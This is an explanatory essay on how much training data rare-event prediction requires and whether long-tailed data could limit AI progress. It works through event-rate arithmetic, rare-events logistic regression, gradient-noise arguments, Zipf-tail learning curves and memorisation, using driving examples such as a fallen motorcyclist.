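# How much data rare-event prediction needs, and whether that could limit AI progress

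## Rare events, long tails and the claim to be tested

Rare-event prediction is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with low-probability events, such as fraudulent bank transactions, production-line faults, tsunamis and uncommon diseases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) includes both identifying and forecasting such events in its definition. A machine-learning model learns from training data, the recorded examples that a program uses to adjust the model's internal numbers. Rare events seldom appear among those examples, which raises the questions of how much data a model needs to handle a rare event well and whether that need could exceed what anyone can supply.

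*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an essay from Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems, describes a motorcycle rider who has fallen and lies in the road facing the oncoming traffic. The essay gives no frequency beyond "extremely rare". Suppose it happens once in a million scenes, and that a scene is twenty seconds of driving, the clip length that *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses for a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. A million scenes then take 231 days of non-stop driving and contain one fallen rider on average, though more than a third of collections that size would contain none. A hundred million scenes take 63 years and contain about a hundred fallen riders. Ten billion take some 6,300 years and contain about ten thousand. A fleet of ten thousand cars driving round the clock could record ten billion scenes in 231 days, but nearly all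 of them would show ordinary traffic.

The event rate, written p, is the probability that one observation contains the event. Here p is 0.000001 per scene. An observation could also be a mile, a document or a patient, so a rate means little without its unit. The number of instances a given learner needs to handle the event well is a separate quantity, written k. A hundred million scenes would contain about 100 instances, which is enough for a learner with a k of 100 but far too few for one with a k of 10,000.

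### How a good average hides a rare failure

Training usually works by pushing down a loss, a number that is high when the model gets an example wrong. The expected loss is the average over everything the model will meet, with each kind of case weighted by its frequency. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, then

expected loss = p × (failure rate on the rare event) + (1 − p) × (failure rate on everything else).

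A model that fails on one ordinary scene in a thousand and on every fallen rider has an expected loss of 0.001001. A second model that is just as good on ordinary scenes and never fails on fallen riders has an expected loss of 0.001000. Both succeed about 99.9% of the time, and a test on ten thousand random scenes would almost never tell them apart. Training also puts little pressure on the first model to improve on fallen riders, because fixing one in a thousand of its ordinary failures lowers the loss as much as eliminating the fallen-rider failure altogether. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that the average time between failures may look acceptable too, even though the model fails every time this scene occurs. Mobileye has its own remedy to promote, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

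Tests of trained systems show the same pattern. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) compared a vehicle detector trained entirely on human labels with one trained partly on another model's labels. They performed equally well on common vehicles, but on rare ones, such as very large vehicles, the first had an average precision of 60.18 and the second 43.59. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found that overall scores concealed performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients. Low prevalence contributed to these differences, as did poor labels, subtle visual signs and misleading correlations.

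A single kind of failure that occurs once in a million scenes might be tolerable, but a hundred thousand different kinds of case, each that rare, would together make up a tenth of all scenes. A long tail consists of many such kinds of case, each rare but together making up a substantial share. Feldman (2019) formalizes this idea in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of subpopulations (species, camera angles, surroundings) whose frequencies differ greatly, and assumes that a learner may be unable to predict well on a subpopulation until it has been trained on at least one example from it.

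Builders of driving datasets define the tail very differently. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, a 2026 dataset paper, ranks kinds of scene by frequency and mostly assigns those beyond the first 80% to the tail, so its tail includes night driving, at 12% of the reference data. Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, kept 6,888 miles using automatic rules, and had people review those. This left about 0.03% of the total, which makes these scenes about 400 times rarer than night driving. *nuReasoning* (2026) counts a scene as valuable tail data only if the unusual element clearly changes what the car does.

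In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) object that people use "long tail" without a formal definition. They argue that the real obstacle is the rarity of dangerous situations in a very complex environment, not the shape of the distribution. They are right about any single kind of event, since finding one instance of a fallen rider takes the same number of scenes whatever else is on the road. But the shape does matter for a system's total error, because it determines how much of that error comes from cases the data barely cover. In driving, the tail may be better measured by its share of the harm, since even 0.03% of the miles could account for much of the danger.

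### Four meanings of "rare"

The plainest meaning of "rare" is *infrequent*. In *Gaussian Mixture Model with Rare Events*, Li, Zhou and Wang (2024) give the example of fraudulent bank transactions, which make up a very small share of all transactions. Writers disagree about how infrequent an event must be to count as rare. Shyalika and colleagues put everything below 1% in one "extremely rare" band, which includes both an event with a rate of one in 200 and an event with a rate of one in a million.

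Li and colleagues distinguish infrequent events from events that are *extreme in size*, which usually lie at the far end of a continuous scale. An example is a flood higher than any on record. A forecaster may have a century of daily river levels that includes many floods but none above a certain height. Predicting a higher flood requires extrapolating beyond the data, and more records of ordinary river levels may not help much.

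Other cases are *absent from the training data* without being unusual in the world. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman imagines a car trained only on sunny days, which might well struggle in rain. He also reports that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Sometimes only a combination of familiar things is missing. Stop signs, poles and pedestrians are all common, but a worker holding a stop sign on its pole calls for different driving from a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed one. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) points out that pets are common in daily life but rare in driving images.

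The distinction between infrequent and absent events affects how to collect data on them. Someone whose driving data lacks rain can drive in the rain. But Koopman also asks what a million Powerball lottery tickets would reveal about the grand prize, whose odds are about 1 in 292 million. That sample would almost certainly not contain a winner. Winning tickets are no more common in any particular region or season, so the only way to find one is to look at more tickets.

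Finally, a case may be *merely difficult*. Detectors miss distant cars that are mostly hidden behind others and touched by only a few pulses of the laser scanner, even though such cars are common. Jiang and colleagues attribute errors on rare objects to a lack of data and errors on hard objects to ambiguity in the scene itself. More examples can reduce only the first kind of error. Both kinds lower the score, so a lack of rare examples is not necessarily why a model stops improving. The meanings also overlap. A fallen rider at night, half hidden by a van, may be infrequent, absent from the data and difficult.

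### Four tasks

How much data a rare event demands also depends on what the model has to do with it.

*Recognising* the event means telling, from the present image, that a person is lying in the road. The learner needs k examples, and their source matters fairly little, so engineers can search old recordings for them or stage them with a dummy. The search can still be laborious. In the collection of Embacher and colleagues, the thirty rarest classes each appear in fewer than 250 of 344,966 images, and the annotation took eight months.

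*Forecasting* an event is harder. To warn of a fall some seconds ahead, a model needs recordings of what preceded real falls and of the many similar moments after which nobody fell. Staged falls are less useful here because their causes differ from those of real falls. Some falls will remain unpredictable however much data the model has, such as those caused by a patch of oil that no sensor detected.

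*Estimating the probability* of the event requires a sample that preserves its natural frequency. A thousand staged falls cannot show how often riders fall. Precision matters because a car that overestimates dangerous behaviour by other road users becomes too cautious, and one that underestimates it fails unexpectedly, as Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of their argument. When the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of one in a hundred thousand is ten times too high, even though the difference is less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

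*Showing that a system seldom fails* on the event is different again, because it requires counting the system's own failures. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) points out that correct driving is hard to define, since a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck may have done the right thing. It therefore estimates the probability that a measure of safety drops below a threshold in normal traffic, rather than trying to prove that the car drives correctly. If a fallen rider appears once in a million scenes and a system copes with 99 of every 100, this kind of failure occurs once in a hundred million scenes. Better systems produce fewer failures to count, and strictly speaking the failure rate has to be estimated again for each new version of the software.

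### The claim in three strengths

People who say that rare events demand too much data may mean any of three things.

1. **Proportional need.** If an event becomes ten times rarer, a model needs at least ten times as much data to handle it equally well.
2. **Rising cost.** Where the data have a long tail, each further cut in error costs more data than the last.
3. **A ceiling.** The need outgrows the supply of data, and so limits general capability, meaning competence across most tasks and not just a narrow few.

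Liu and Feng come close to claiming proportional need when they write that the data required "often grows dramatically with the rarity of events". In their 2024 version, they write that the noise in the training signal grows exponentially with rarity, which they define as −log₁₀ p, or 6 for a one-in-a-million event. Each added unit of rarity is a tenfold fall in p, so exponential growth on this scale is the same as growth in proportion to 1/p.

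An experiment could test whether data needs grow in proportion to rarity by thinning out one kind of event in the training data and leaving the rest alone. The claim would be supported if the total data required rose at least as fast as the event's rate fell, and a slower rise would count against it. If a model needed only twice the data for an event ten times rarer, it would presumably be drawing on more common cases that resemble the rare one, which is known as transfer. Better ways of searching recordings for rare events would not refute the claim, because someone must still record the many ordinary scenes among which the rare ones occur, but they would reduce how much data people have to label and the model has to train on.

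The claim that each improvement takes more data than the last concerns the learning curve, the relation between a model's error on new cases and the size of its training set. This pattern can occur without a long tail. If error falls in simple inverse proportion to data, going from 1% to 0.5% might take a second million examples, and going on to 0.25% would take two million more. To be about tails, the claim must be that a longer tail makes the curve shallower, so that the data needed grows faster than it otherwise would. Evidence for this would be curves that flatten as experimenters lengthen the tail and change nothing else, with the remaining errors concentrated in rare kinds of case. Evidence against it would be a curve on which error shrinks exponentially, since every halving then takes the same amount of additional data, or a flat curve whose remaining errors are in cases that are difficult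 but not rare. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) review evidence for power laws and for exponentials, along with cases where more data made performance worse, and conclude that no universal model exists, so one curve from one system will not settle whether the claim is true.

*Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on driving simulation, makes a verbal argument that rare events become more and more expensive to collect, because each extra hour from a fleet brings mostly common scenarios. This is not quite right for any single kind of event. If conditions stay the same, the thousandth hour is as likely as the first to contain a fallen rider. But finding kinds of event that the collection still lacks does become more expensive, because the more common kinds tend to turn up first.

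Fewer writers commit to the much stronger claim that there is a ceiling on progress. In a companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) use a simplified model to argue that rarer cases need disproportionately more data and that heavier tails slow learning. They describe limits that simple scaling cannot overcome, but conclude that developers can get around them by using data more cleverly. Koopman is more pessimistic, though only about driving, where he argues that the distribution may be so heavy-tailed that collecting enough rare events to handle everything autonomously is impractical.

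Extending that worry to general capability would require showing that performance on rare cases stalls at a level set by the number of recorded examples, that sources of further examples are running out, and that nothing else can replace them. Steady improvement on rare cases without matching growth in recorded examples would be strong evidence against the claim. Human drivers are already a partial counterexample. Liu and Feng observe that humans typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and they list better generalisation and reasoning among the possible solutions for machines. A hundred hours is 18,000 twenty-second scenes. If a fallen rider appears in one scene in a million, fewer than two learners in a hundred would have met one by the end of their training, yet we would still expect nearly all of them to brake. Learners also bring many years of experience of people, motorcycles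 and falls, so the comparison is better evidence of how much driving data a learner needs than of how much data the learner needs in total.

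## How many observations it takes to learn one rare event

At an event rate of p, N observations contain Np instances on average, so a learner that needs k instances needs about

N = k/p

observations. The need grows in exact proportion to the event's rarity as long as k stays the same. Counting cannot show whether it does, because k depends on the learner.

### Waiting for the event

The rule gives an average, so a particular dataset may contain fewer instances. The event is absent from one observation with probability 1 − p, and from all N independent observations with probability (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−Np) when p is small. After 1/p observations, enough for one instance on average, the chance of having seen none is still e^(−1), or about 37%. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3/p observations, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The proportion of extra observations needed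 for 95% confidence shrinks as k grows. A 95% chance of at least 100 instances takes about 117/p observations, only 17% more than the 100/p that give 100 on average.

Estimating the rate itself takes more data. The estimate is the number of instances divided by N. The number of instances varies between samples with a standard deviation of about √(Np), so the estimate has a typical relative error of about 1/√(Np). A hundred instances give a relative error of 10%, and reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many instances. With a million observations, the typical relative error is about 3% for a rate of 1 in 1,000, but about 100% for a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

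| | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations for one instance on average (1/p) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Chance that this many contain no instance | 37% | 37% |
| Observations for a 95% chance of at least one (3/p) | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Observations for 100 instances on average (100/p) | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Relative error of a rate estimated from 100 instances | 10% | 10% |
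| Observations for a relative error of 1% (10,000/p) | 10 million | 10 billion |

These figures assume that observations are independent, which is often optimistic. If ten passing cars record the same fallen rider, their ten scenes provide little more information than one. If every fall appeared in ten scenes, the rate of separate falls would be p/10 per scene, and a 95% chance of recording at least one would take 30/p scenes instead of 3/p.

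### Whether k stays the same

Logistic regression is a convenient model for checking this because statisticians can derive its errors mathematically. It gives each observation a score, α + βx, where x is a measured feature, and converts the score into a probability. The intercept α sets the baseline, which is very low for a rare event. The slope β determines how strongly the feature changes the odds. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of x multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

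*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) studies the errors in α and β when the sample grows while the event becomes rarer and the slope stays constant. In large samples, errors usually shrink as 1/√N. Wang proved that in this case the rate depends only on the number of events in the sample, n₁, and the errors shrink as 1/√n₁.

A simulation in the same paper illustrates this. The smallest dataset had 1,000 observations and an event rate of 1 in 50, and the largest had a million observations and a rate of 1 in 6,250, so the expected number of events rose only from 20 to 160. A thousand times more data reduced the average squared error of the slope only ninefold, roughly in line with the eightfold increase in events. At all four rates tested, the squared error multiplied by the number of events stayed between 1.00 and 1.21. So k, the number of events needed to estimate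 a slope of 1 with a typical error of 0.1, is about 100 to 121 at any of these rates. The total sample needed rises from about 6,000 observations at the highest rate to about 675,000 at the lowest, as N = k/p predicts.

This is because the slope depends mostly on the difference between the feature's average among events and its average among non-events. Uncertainty about the first average shrinks as 1/n₁, and uncertainty about the second shrinks as non-events are added. With 160 events and a million non-events, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the events, and a second million non-events would hardly reduce it.

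The political scientists King and Zeng had noticed this long before. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) points out that an observation contributes information in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the probability the model gives that the observation is an event. This product is 0.25 when π is one half and about 0.0001 when π is 1 in 10,000. If the model explains anything, π will usually be higher for events than for non-events, so an additional event adds more information than an additional non-event.

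They also found that logistic regression underestimates an event's probability when the sample contains few events, even if it has thousands of observations. For a simple case in which the slope is already known and the event is rare, they approximate the error in the intercept as −0.5/n₁, where n₁ is the number of events, so the total sample size again hardly matters. The estimated probability would be about 10% too low with five events and about 1% too low with fifty.

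Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*, show that in large samples the relative error of a probability estimated by logistic regression cannot fall below a constant times 1/√(Np), where N is the number of observations and p is the highest probability the event has under any circumstances. The error from simply counting instances has the same form, so fitting a model to features does not by itself remove the need for the number of observations to grow in proportion to 1/p for a given relative error.

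### What discarding non-events saves

If non-events carry so little information, an analyst can throw most of them away. King and Zeng illustrate this with 303,814 observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, of which only 1,042 are of pairs at war. Many of the others are of pairs with little relationship, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia. King and Zeng advise keeping every war and seldom more than two to five non-events for each. At two per war, the analyst would keep 3,126 observations, about 1% of the total.

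A rough calculation helps explain such advice. If an analyst compares a feature's average value in events and non-events, and the feature varies equally in both groups, keeping c non-events per event multiplies the variance of the comparison by about 1 + 1/c, relative to keeping them all. One non-event per event doubles the variance, five raise it by 20%, and twenty-five raise it by 4%. Wang found a similar pattern in a simulated sample of 100,000 with about 400 events. Keeping roughly one non-event per event lost a good deal of precision, but keeping a tenth of the non-events, or about 25 per event, lost almost none.

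Copying the events until they equal the non-events in number adds computation but no information. In Wang's analysis, random copying can also raise the variance by up to a quarter, because some events happen to be copied more often than others.

Discarding non-events distorts the model's intercept. A model trained on five non-events per event would give the event a probability of one in six. King and Zeng correct this by subtracting a term that depends on the event's share of the sample and its share of the population. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the correction is about 12.2 on the model's log-odds scale. The slope needs no correction if the model has the right form. Correcting the intercept requires knowing the true rate, so someone must still count the discarded observations.

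How much money this saves depends on whether someone has already identified the events. Historians have lists of wars, so King and Zeng could find all the events without examining 303,814 pairs. The expensive part was measuring explanatory variables for each pair, and they estimate that researchers could avoid about 99% of that expense. Nobody has a list of the moments when a rider lay in front of a car, so someone still has to record and search all k/p scenes. Discarding non-events then saves only storage, detailed labelling and training time.

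It can also go wrong if the events and non-events come from different sources. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver-cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients also differ in having sought care and found the right specialist, and a model may learn those differences instead. A driving dataset that combined falls staged on a test track with ordinary scenes from city streets would have the same flaw, because the model might learn to recognise the test track.

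A learner more complicated than a regression on a few features also needs many ordinary scenes. At an event rate of one in a million, a detector that finds every fallen rider but raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 ordinary scenes would produce about ten false alarms for each real rider. A training set would need about 300,000 ordinary scenes to have a 95% chance of including even one that confuses the detector. A set with 100 riders and five ordinary scenes for each has only 500 ordinary scenes. Logistic regression can work with so few because it assumes a simple relation between feature and odds, which it extends to cases it has not seen. A neural network that has to learn what a rolled-up carpet looks like gets much less help from such assumptions.

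Wang proves the result for logistic regression and conjectures that it holds for rare-event data generally. A later paper, *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021), describes a method that keeps all the events and bases the chance of keeping each non-event on its features. The method can therefore be made more likely to keep ordinary cases that resemble the event, which would probably be sensible for the carpet.

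### How ordinary examples drown out rare ones

Surplus non-events can do harm in deep learning, according to Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity" argument, whereas in logistic regression they are merely useless.

Neural networks usually learn by following a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's performance. Computing the gradient over every input the model might receive is impossible, so the training program takes a batch of n examples, computes the gradient for each one and averages the results. The average is an estimate of the full gradient, with random error that depends on which examples are in the batch.

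Liu and Feng consider a task in which ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Individual contributions can still be large, but they point in different directions and would cancel out over an infinite amount of data. The gradient can be estimated from a batch by averaging all the contributions, or by setting the ordinary ones to zero before averaging. Both estimates are right on average, but the first has a larger variance. If ordinary contributions are typically as large as those from rare events, its variance is at least 1/p times that of the second, where p is the event rate. That is a factor of 1,000 for an event rate of 1 in 1,000 and a factor of a million for a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

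Suppose a batch of a million scenes contains one fallen rider, and each scene makes a contribution of size about 1. The rider's contribution is in a useful direction. The other 999,999 contributions mostly cancel, but random sums of this kind leave a remainder of about the square root of the number of contributions, which here is about 1,000, or a thousand times the size of the rider's contribution.

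The theorem concerns variance, but we can derive a data requirement from it. In a batch of n examples, the useful contributions add up to about np and the rest to about √n. The two are equal when n is 1/p², which is a million examples for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a trillion for a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. If the ordinary contributions are set to zero, the only noise comes from variation among the np rare examples, and n only needs to be of the order of 1/p. So under Liu and Feng's assumptions, the data needed for one decent gradient estimate may grow with 1/p² if the learner cannot tell which examples matter, but grows only with 1/p if it can.

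Those assumptions are hard to satisfy together in ordinary supervised training. Liu and Feng defend the equal size of the contributions by noting that the parameters are random when training begins. At that stage, however, the model still has a lot to learn from ordinary scenes, so their average contribution is not zero. Once the model has learned those scenes, their average contribution approaches zero, but if each scene has one right answer, the individual contributions also shrink, and so does the noise. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly. The theorem better fits their example task, training simulated traffic to behave dangerously around a car under test, because uneventful traffic usually contains no information about how to do that at any stage of training.

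They propose training on the rare events alone, but acknowledge that these are hard to identify. In the 2022 version of their argument, they warn that recordings of crashes would not be enough, because the gradient also depends on near misses that the car handled well. A crash recording may also contain nothing relevant until another driver does something dangerous.

### An argument for a quadratic cost

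The noise from ordinary examples would persist throughout training if those examples had no single right answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua base their argument about the tail on this idea. Their derivation appears in an opinion post on Mobileye's website, not in a reviewed paper, but it is short enough to check. A companion post from the same day presents Meteor, an in-house tool, as the company's way around the problem.

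In one thought experiment, a small neural network must choose between two labels. Nine-tenths of its data are examples of a common type, for which both labels are equally correct and a coin toss decides which one is recorded. Similarly, a real driver may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, but the recording shows only the side the driver chose. The remaining tenth of the data consists of many different rare examples. Each has one fixed label, which the network can learn by adjusting its weights along one particular direction in a d-dimensional space.

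The network learns by stochastic gradient descent for T steps. At each step, it receives one example and shifts its weights slightly to fit that example better.

1. **Signal.** A rare example with probability p has appeared about pT times. Its label never changes, so each appearance shifts the weights the same way along its direction. The total shift is proportional to pT.
2. **Noise.** The common examples have appeared about 0.9T times. Even if the network already gives each label a probability of one half, which is the best possible answer, every coin toss still shifts the weights towards the label that came up. These shifts average zero but accumulate like a random walk, whose typical distance from its start grows as √T. Only about 1/√d of each shift falls along the rare example's direction, so the noise there is about √(T/d).
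3. **Ratio.** Dividing pT by √(T/d) gives p√(Td).
4. **Condition.** To learn the rare label reliably, the network needs this ratio to be at least about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²).

If d is 1,000, for example, the formula gives 1,000 steps at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same as 1/p. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, it gives a billion steps, a thousand times more than 1/p. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the derivation drops constants. The quadratic scaling also applies only when p is below 1/d. For more common examples, the formula gives fewer than the roughly 1/p steps it takes to see the example once, so that wait sets the limit.

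Here k, the number of times the network needs to see the rare example, is about pT = 1/(d·p), or 1,000 in the one-in-a-million case. An event ten times rarer would need ten times as many appearances and a hundred times as many steps, so this is one way k could fail to stay constant. Reusing the data would not obviously help, because each pass repeats the same coin tosses along with the same rare examples. The ratio of signal to noise stays the same until the network starts to memorise the tosses.

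### Whether the cost lies in the data or the learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that a heavy tail combined with ambiguity creates "fundamental information-theoretic limits". Such a limit would apply to any learner, because the data would not contain the answer. But their construction has no such limit at 1/(d·p²).

A learner that stores every example with its label, and looks up the label when the example returns, needs to see each rare example only once. This is because rare labels in the construction are fixed and each rare example is identical every time it appears. The coin tosses on common examples do not affect the stored entry. After 3/p observations, this learner has a 95% chance of having stored a given rare label. When p is one in a million, that is three million observations, compared with about a billion steps for gradient descent with a d of 1,000.

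No learner can do much better than the lookup learner here, because the rare labels are arbitrary and other examples contain no information about them. The construction's information-theoretic limit is therefore on the order of 1/p. The extra factor of 1/(d·p) comes from how this network learns.

A lookup table would be useless on a real road because no two fallen riders look exactly alike. A practical learner has to judge similarity, which raises k above one. Ambiguous cases also raise k. If the recorded response to a rare event is the right one only 80% of the time, a learner that takes the majority over seven instances will be right about 97% of the time, and collecting seven instances takes roughly 7/p observations. Neither complication makes k grow as the event becomes rarer.

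In this construction, gradient descent may not scale quadratically throughout training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a set of weights that solves the problem, in which the hidden units responsible for rare examples have zero output on common ones. A unit of the type they use passes no gradient to its incoming weights when its output is zero, so once the network was close to that solution, the coin tosses would no longer disturb those units. The noise estimate holds only while the units still react to common examples, and the post does not derive how long that lasts or report any training runs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would scale even worse, but deeper networks might also learn to separate common and rare examples sooner. Training the same network once with coin-toss labels on the common examples and once with fixed labels could help settle this, by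 showing whether the number of steps grows as 1/p² only with the coin-toss labels.

Li and colleagues give a clearer example of a difficulty caused by the learning method. They studied how to separate a rare group from a common one when no observation is labelled. The standard method, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, alternates between guessing which group each observation belongs to and re-estimating the groups from those guesses. As the rare group's share shrinks towards zero, each round removes a smaller fraction of the remaining error. If each round left 99.9% of the error, halving it would take almost 700 rounds over the same data. Labelling some of the observations made the algorithm converge much faster, in theory and in simulations. Better algorithms and a few labels can remove the slow convergence, but the learner still needs enough rare cases. Li and colleagues had to assume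 that Np, the expected number of rare cases, grows without limit, because the rare group's properties cannot be estimated accurately from a handful of members even if every label is known.

Whether the quadratic requirement comes from the data or from the learner matters because a company can change its learner without recording more driving. For example, it can show the network ordinary scenes less often or use a different training method. Neither change would help if the requirement came from the data. The arguments support a requirement of k/p observations for events that nothing else in the data resembles. They support a quadratic requirement only for certain learners under certain conditions, though these may include learners that engineers use.

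Even the proportional need for data applies only when the rare event has nothing useful in common with more frequent ones. Faletto and Bien examine events that come at the end of a sequence, such as buying a product online after seeing an advertisement and clicking on it. Clicks are far more common than purchases. If each feature has the same effect on both steps, a model can learn these effects, called slopes, from the clicks, and their theory shows that it can estimate them precisely however rare purchases are. This assumption is often too strong, since some people click and then find that the product is not what they expected. Faletto and Bien therefore let the slopes differ between steps but penalise the differences, and in their experiments this method could estimate rare probabilities better than ordinary logistic regression. A driving model might learn from near falls in a similar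 way. The common steps cannot supply the intercept, which sets how often the last step occurs and remains difficult to estimate for a very rare event even when the slopes are known.

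## How a long tail of rare cases slows learning

A driving system has to handle fallen riders, loose horses, burst water mains and thousands of other kinds of rare event. Each kind has its own rate p, and the system needs about k/p observations to learn it. How quickly the total error falls therefore depends on how many rare kinds there are and how rare each one is.

### Zipf's law and the missing mass

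Zipf's law is the usual mathematical description of a long tail. If we rank the kinds of case from most to least common, the i-th has a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is the Zipf exponent. The closer β is to 1, the heavier the tail. Kinds beyond the hundredth make up about 0.6% of all cases when β is 2, and about 27% when β is 1.25.

Word frequencies are the best-known example. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, gives an exponent of about 1 for words but warns that no simple formula fits exactly. An exponent of exactly 1 cannot hold for an endless list of words, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, counted the first 20,469 words of one book and found that more than half of the different words appeared only once.

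The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds of case that a sample does not yet contain, or the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The probabilities of unseen kinds are unknown, but the Good–Turing estimate approximates their total by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

Suppose a driver logs 20 unusual scenes: eight double-parked vans, five sets of roadworks, three cyclists riding the wrong way, and one each of a loose dog, a ladder in the road, a horse and a fallen tree. Four kinds appear once, so the estimated missing mass, or the chance that the next unusual scene will be of a kind not yet logged, is 4/20, or 20%. The estimate treats a scene picked at random from the log as if it were the next one the driver will meet. The other 19 scenes lack its kind only if it is one of the four that appear once, which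 happens 20% of the time.

This estimate is very rough because it rests on only four singletons, and no method can guarantee a small relative error for every possible distribution. The estimate also doesn't show whether the missing 20% is one fairly common kind that the driver happened not to meet or a thousand very rare ones.

### The learning curve of a learner that memorises

Hutter used the missing mass to work out how a long tail affects learning. His learner works like the lookup learner described earlier. It is always right on kinds it has seen and always wrong on new ones, so its expected error after N observations is the expected missing mass:

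error = sum over all kinds i of p_i × (1 − p_i)^N.

Each term is the probability that a kind was absent from all N observations and then turns up. Kinds with a probability well above 1/N have almost certainly appeared already, and kinds with a probability well below 1/N mostly have not. The boundary lies where i^(−β) is about 1/N, which is at a rank of about N^(1/β). The remaining error is roughly the total probability of everything beyond that rank. For a Zipf distribution, the total beyond rank i is proportional to i^(−(β−1)). Substituting N^(1/β) for i gives

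error ∝ N^(−(β−1)/β).

When β is 2, the error falls as 1/√N. A sample of 10,000 observations contains about 140 kinds and has a missing mass of about 0.7%, while a sample of a million contains about 1,400 and has a missing mass of about 0.07%. To cut its error tenfold, the learner has to find ten times as many kinds, which takes a hundred times as much data because the new kinds are rarer. Hutter checked the formula numerically for β = 2 and β = 1.1, and the fitted exponents were close to the predicted 1/2 and 1/11.

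Needing several examples of each kind does not change the exponent that relates error to the amount of data. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Effective Frontiers* for a learner that must see every pattern a fixed number of times. If the learner needs 100 examples of every kind instead of one, it needs roughly 100 times as much data to reach any given error, but each further tenfold cut in error multiplies the data by the same factor as before. According to Hutter, noisy labels also leave the Zipf exponent's effect unchanged, although they add a floor below which the error cannot fall and a term that shrinks as the learner averages out the noise.

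The exponent does change if k grows as events become rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument about ambiguous labels, for example, makes the need grow as 1/p² instead of 1/p. After N observations, the boundary then lies at a probability of about 1/√N, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua get

error ∝ N^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

The table shows how much more data each tenfold cut in error requires. Engineers sometimes call such a cut a "nine" of reliability because it adds a nine to the success rate, for example by raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

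| Zipf exponent β | Error, if the need grows as 1/p | Data for a tenfold cut | Error, if the need grows as 1/p² | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | N^(−1/2) | 100 times more | N^(−1/4) | 10,000 times more |
| 1.5 | N^(−1/3) | 1,000 times more | N^(−1/6) | 1 million times more |
| 1.25 | N^(−1/5) | 100,000 times more | N^(−1/10) | 10 billion times more |

These factors multiply, so with β = 1.5 and a data need that grows as 1/p, two nines take a million times more data and three take a billion times more. For learners of this kind, a heavier tail therefore makes the learning curve shallower, as the claim of rising data needs requires.

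The result depends on the list of rare kinds being endless, or at least far longer than the data can cover. With 1,000 equally common kinds, Hutter's learner has an error of about e^(−N/1,000) after N observations, so each tenfold cut in error takes about 2,300 more observations, however small the error already is. If a finite list has unequal frequencies, the error can look like a power law for a long time, but it falls exponentially once the data cover the rarest kinds. For the words in Hutter's book, the true error eventually fell faster than the fitted power law for this reason. This faster decline may not help much in practice, because if the rarest kind that matters has a rate of one in a trillion, the exponential phase begins only after about a trillion observations.

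Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction has a finite list of rare examples, roughly equal in number to the network's hidden units times its input dimensions. With 1,000 of each, the list has about a million examples. Their power law must therefore end at some point, even if the quadratic need for data is real.

They also describe β = 2 as a moderate tail like that of natural language, but the exponent for words is about 1. Under both formulas, the error hardly falls at all at that exponent. Language models do improve with more data, so they cannot be learning a separate, unrelated fact for each word. If a Zipf distribution governs their progress, it must be over something else, such as facts, rules or skills, whose frequencies are much harder to count.

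### Why the best learner memorises single examples

Feldman argues that when data has a long tail of rare cases, the most accurate learner has to memorise some of its training examples. He counts an example as memorised if the learner labels it correctly after training on it and probably would not have otherwise. Memorising is usually considered a fault in machine learning, because a model can store its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

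When a kind of bird appears only once in a training set of n images, remembering its label will help if the kind has a frequency of about 1/n, because more such birds will probably turn up in the next n images. Remembering it is useless if the bird is a freak case that will almost never recur. The learner can't tell which it is from one example. It does better by storing all singletons than by ignoring them, because ignoring them would mean giving up on the uncommon kinds too. The same reasoning can justify memorising wrong labels, because the learner has nothing else to check them against.

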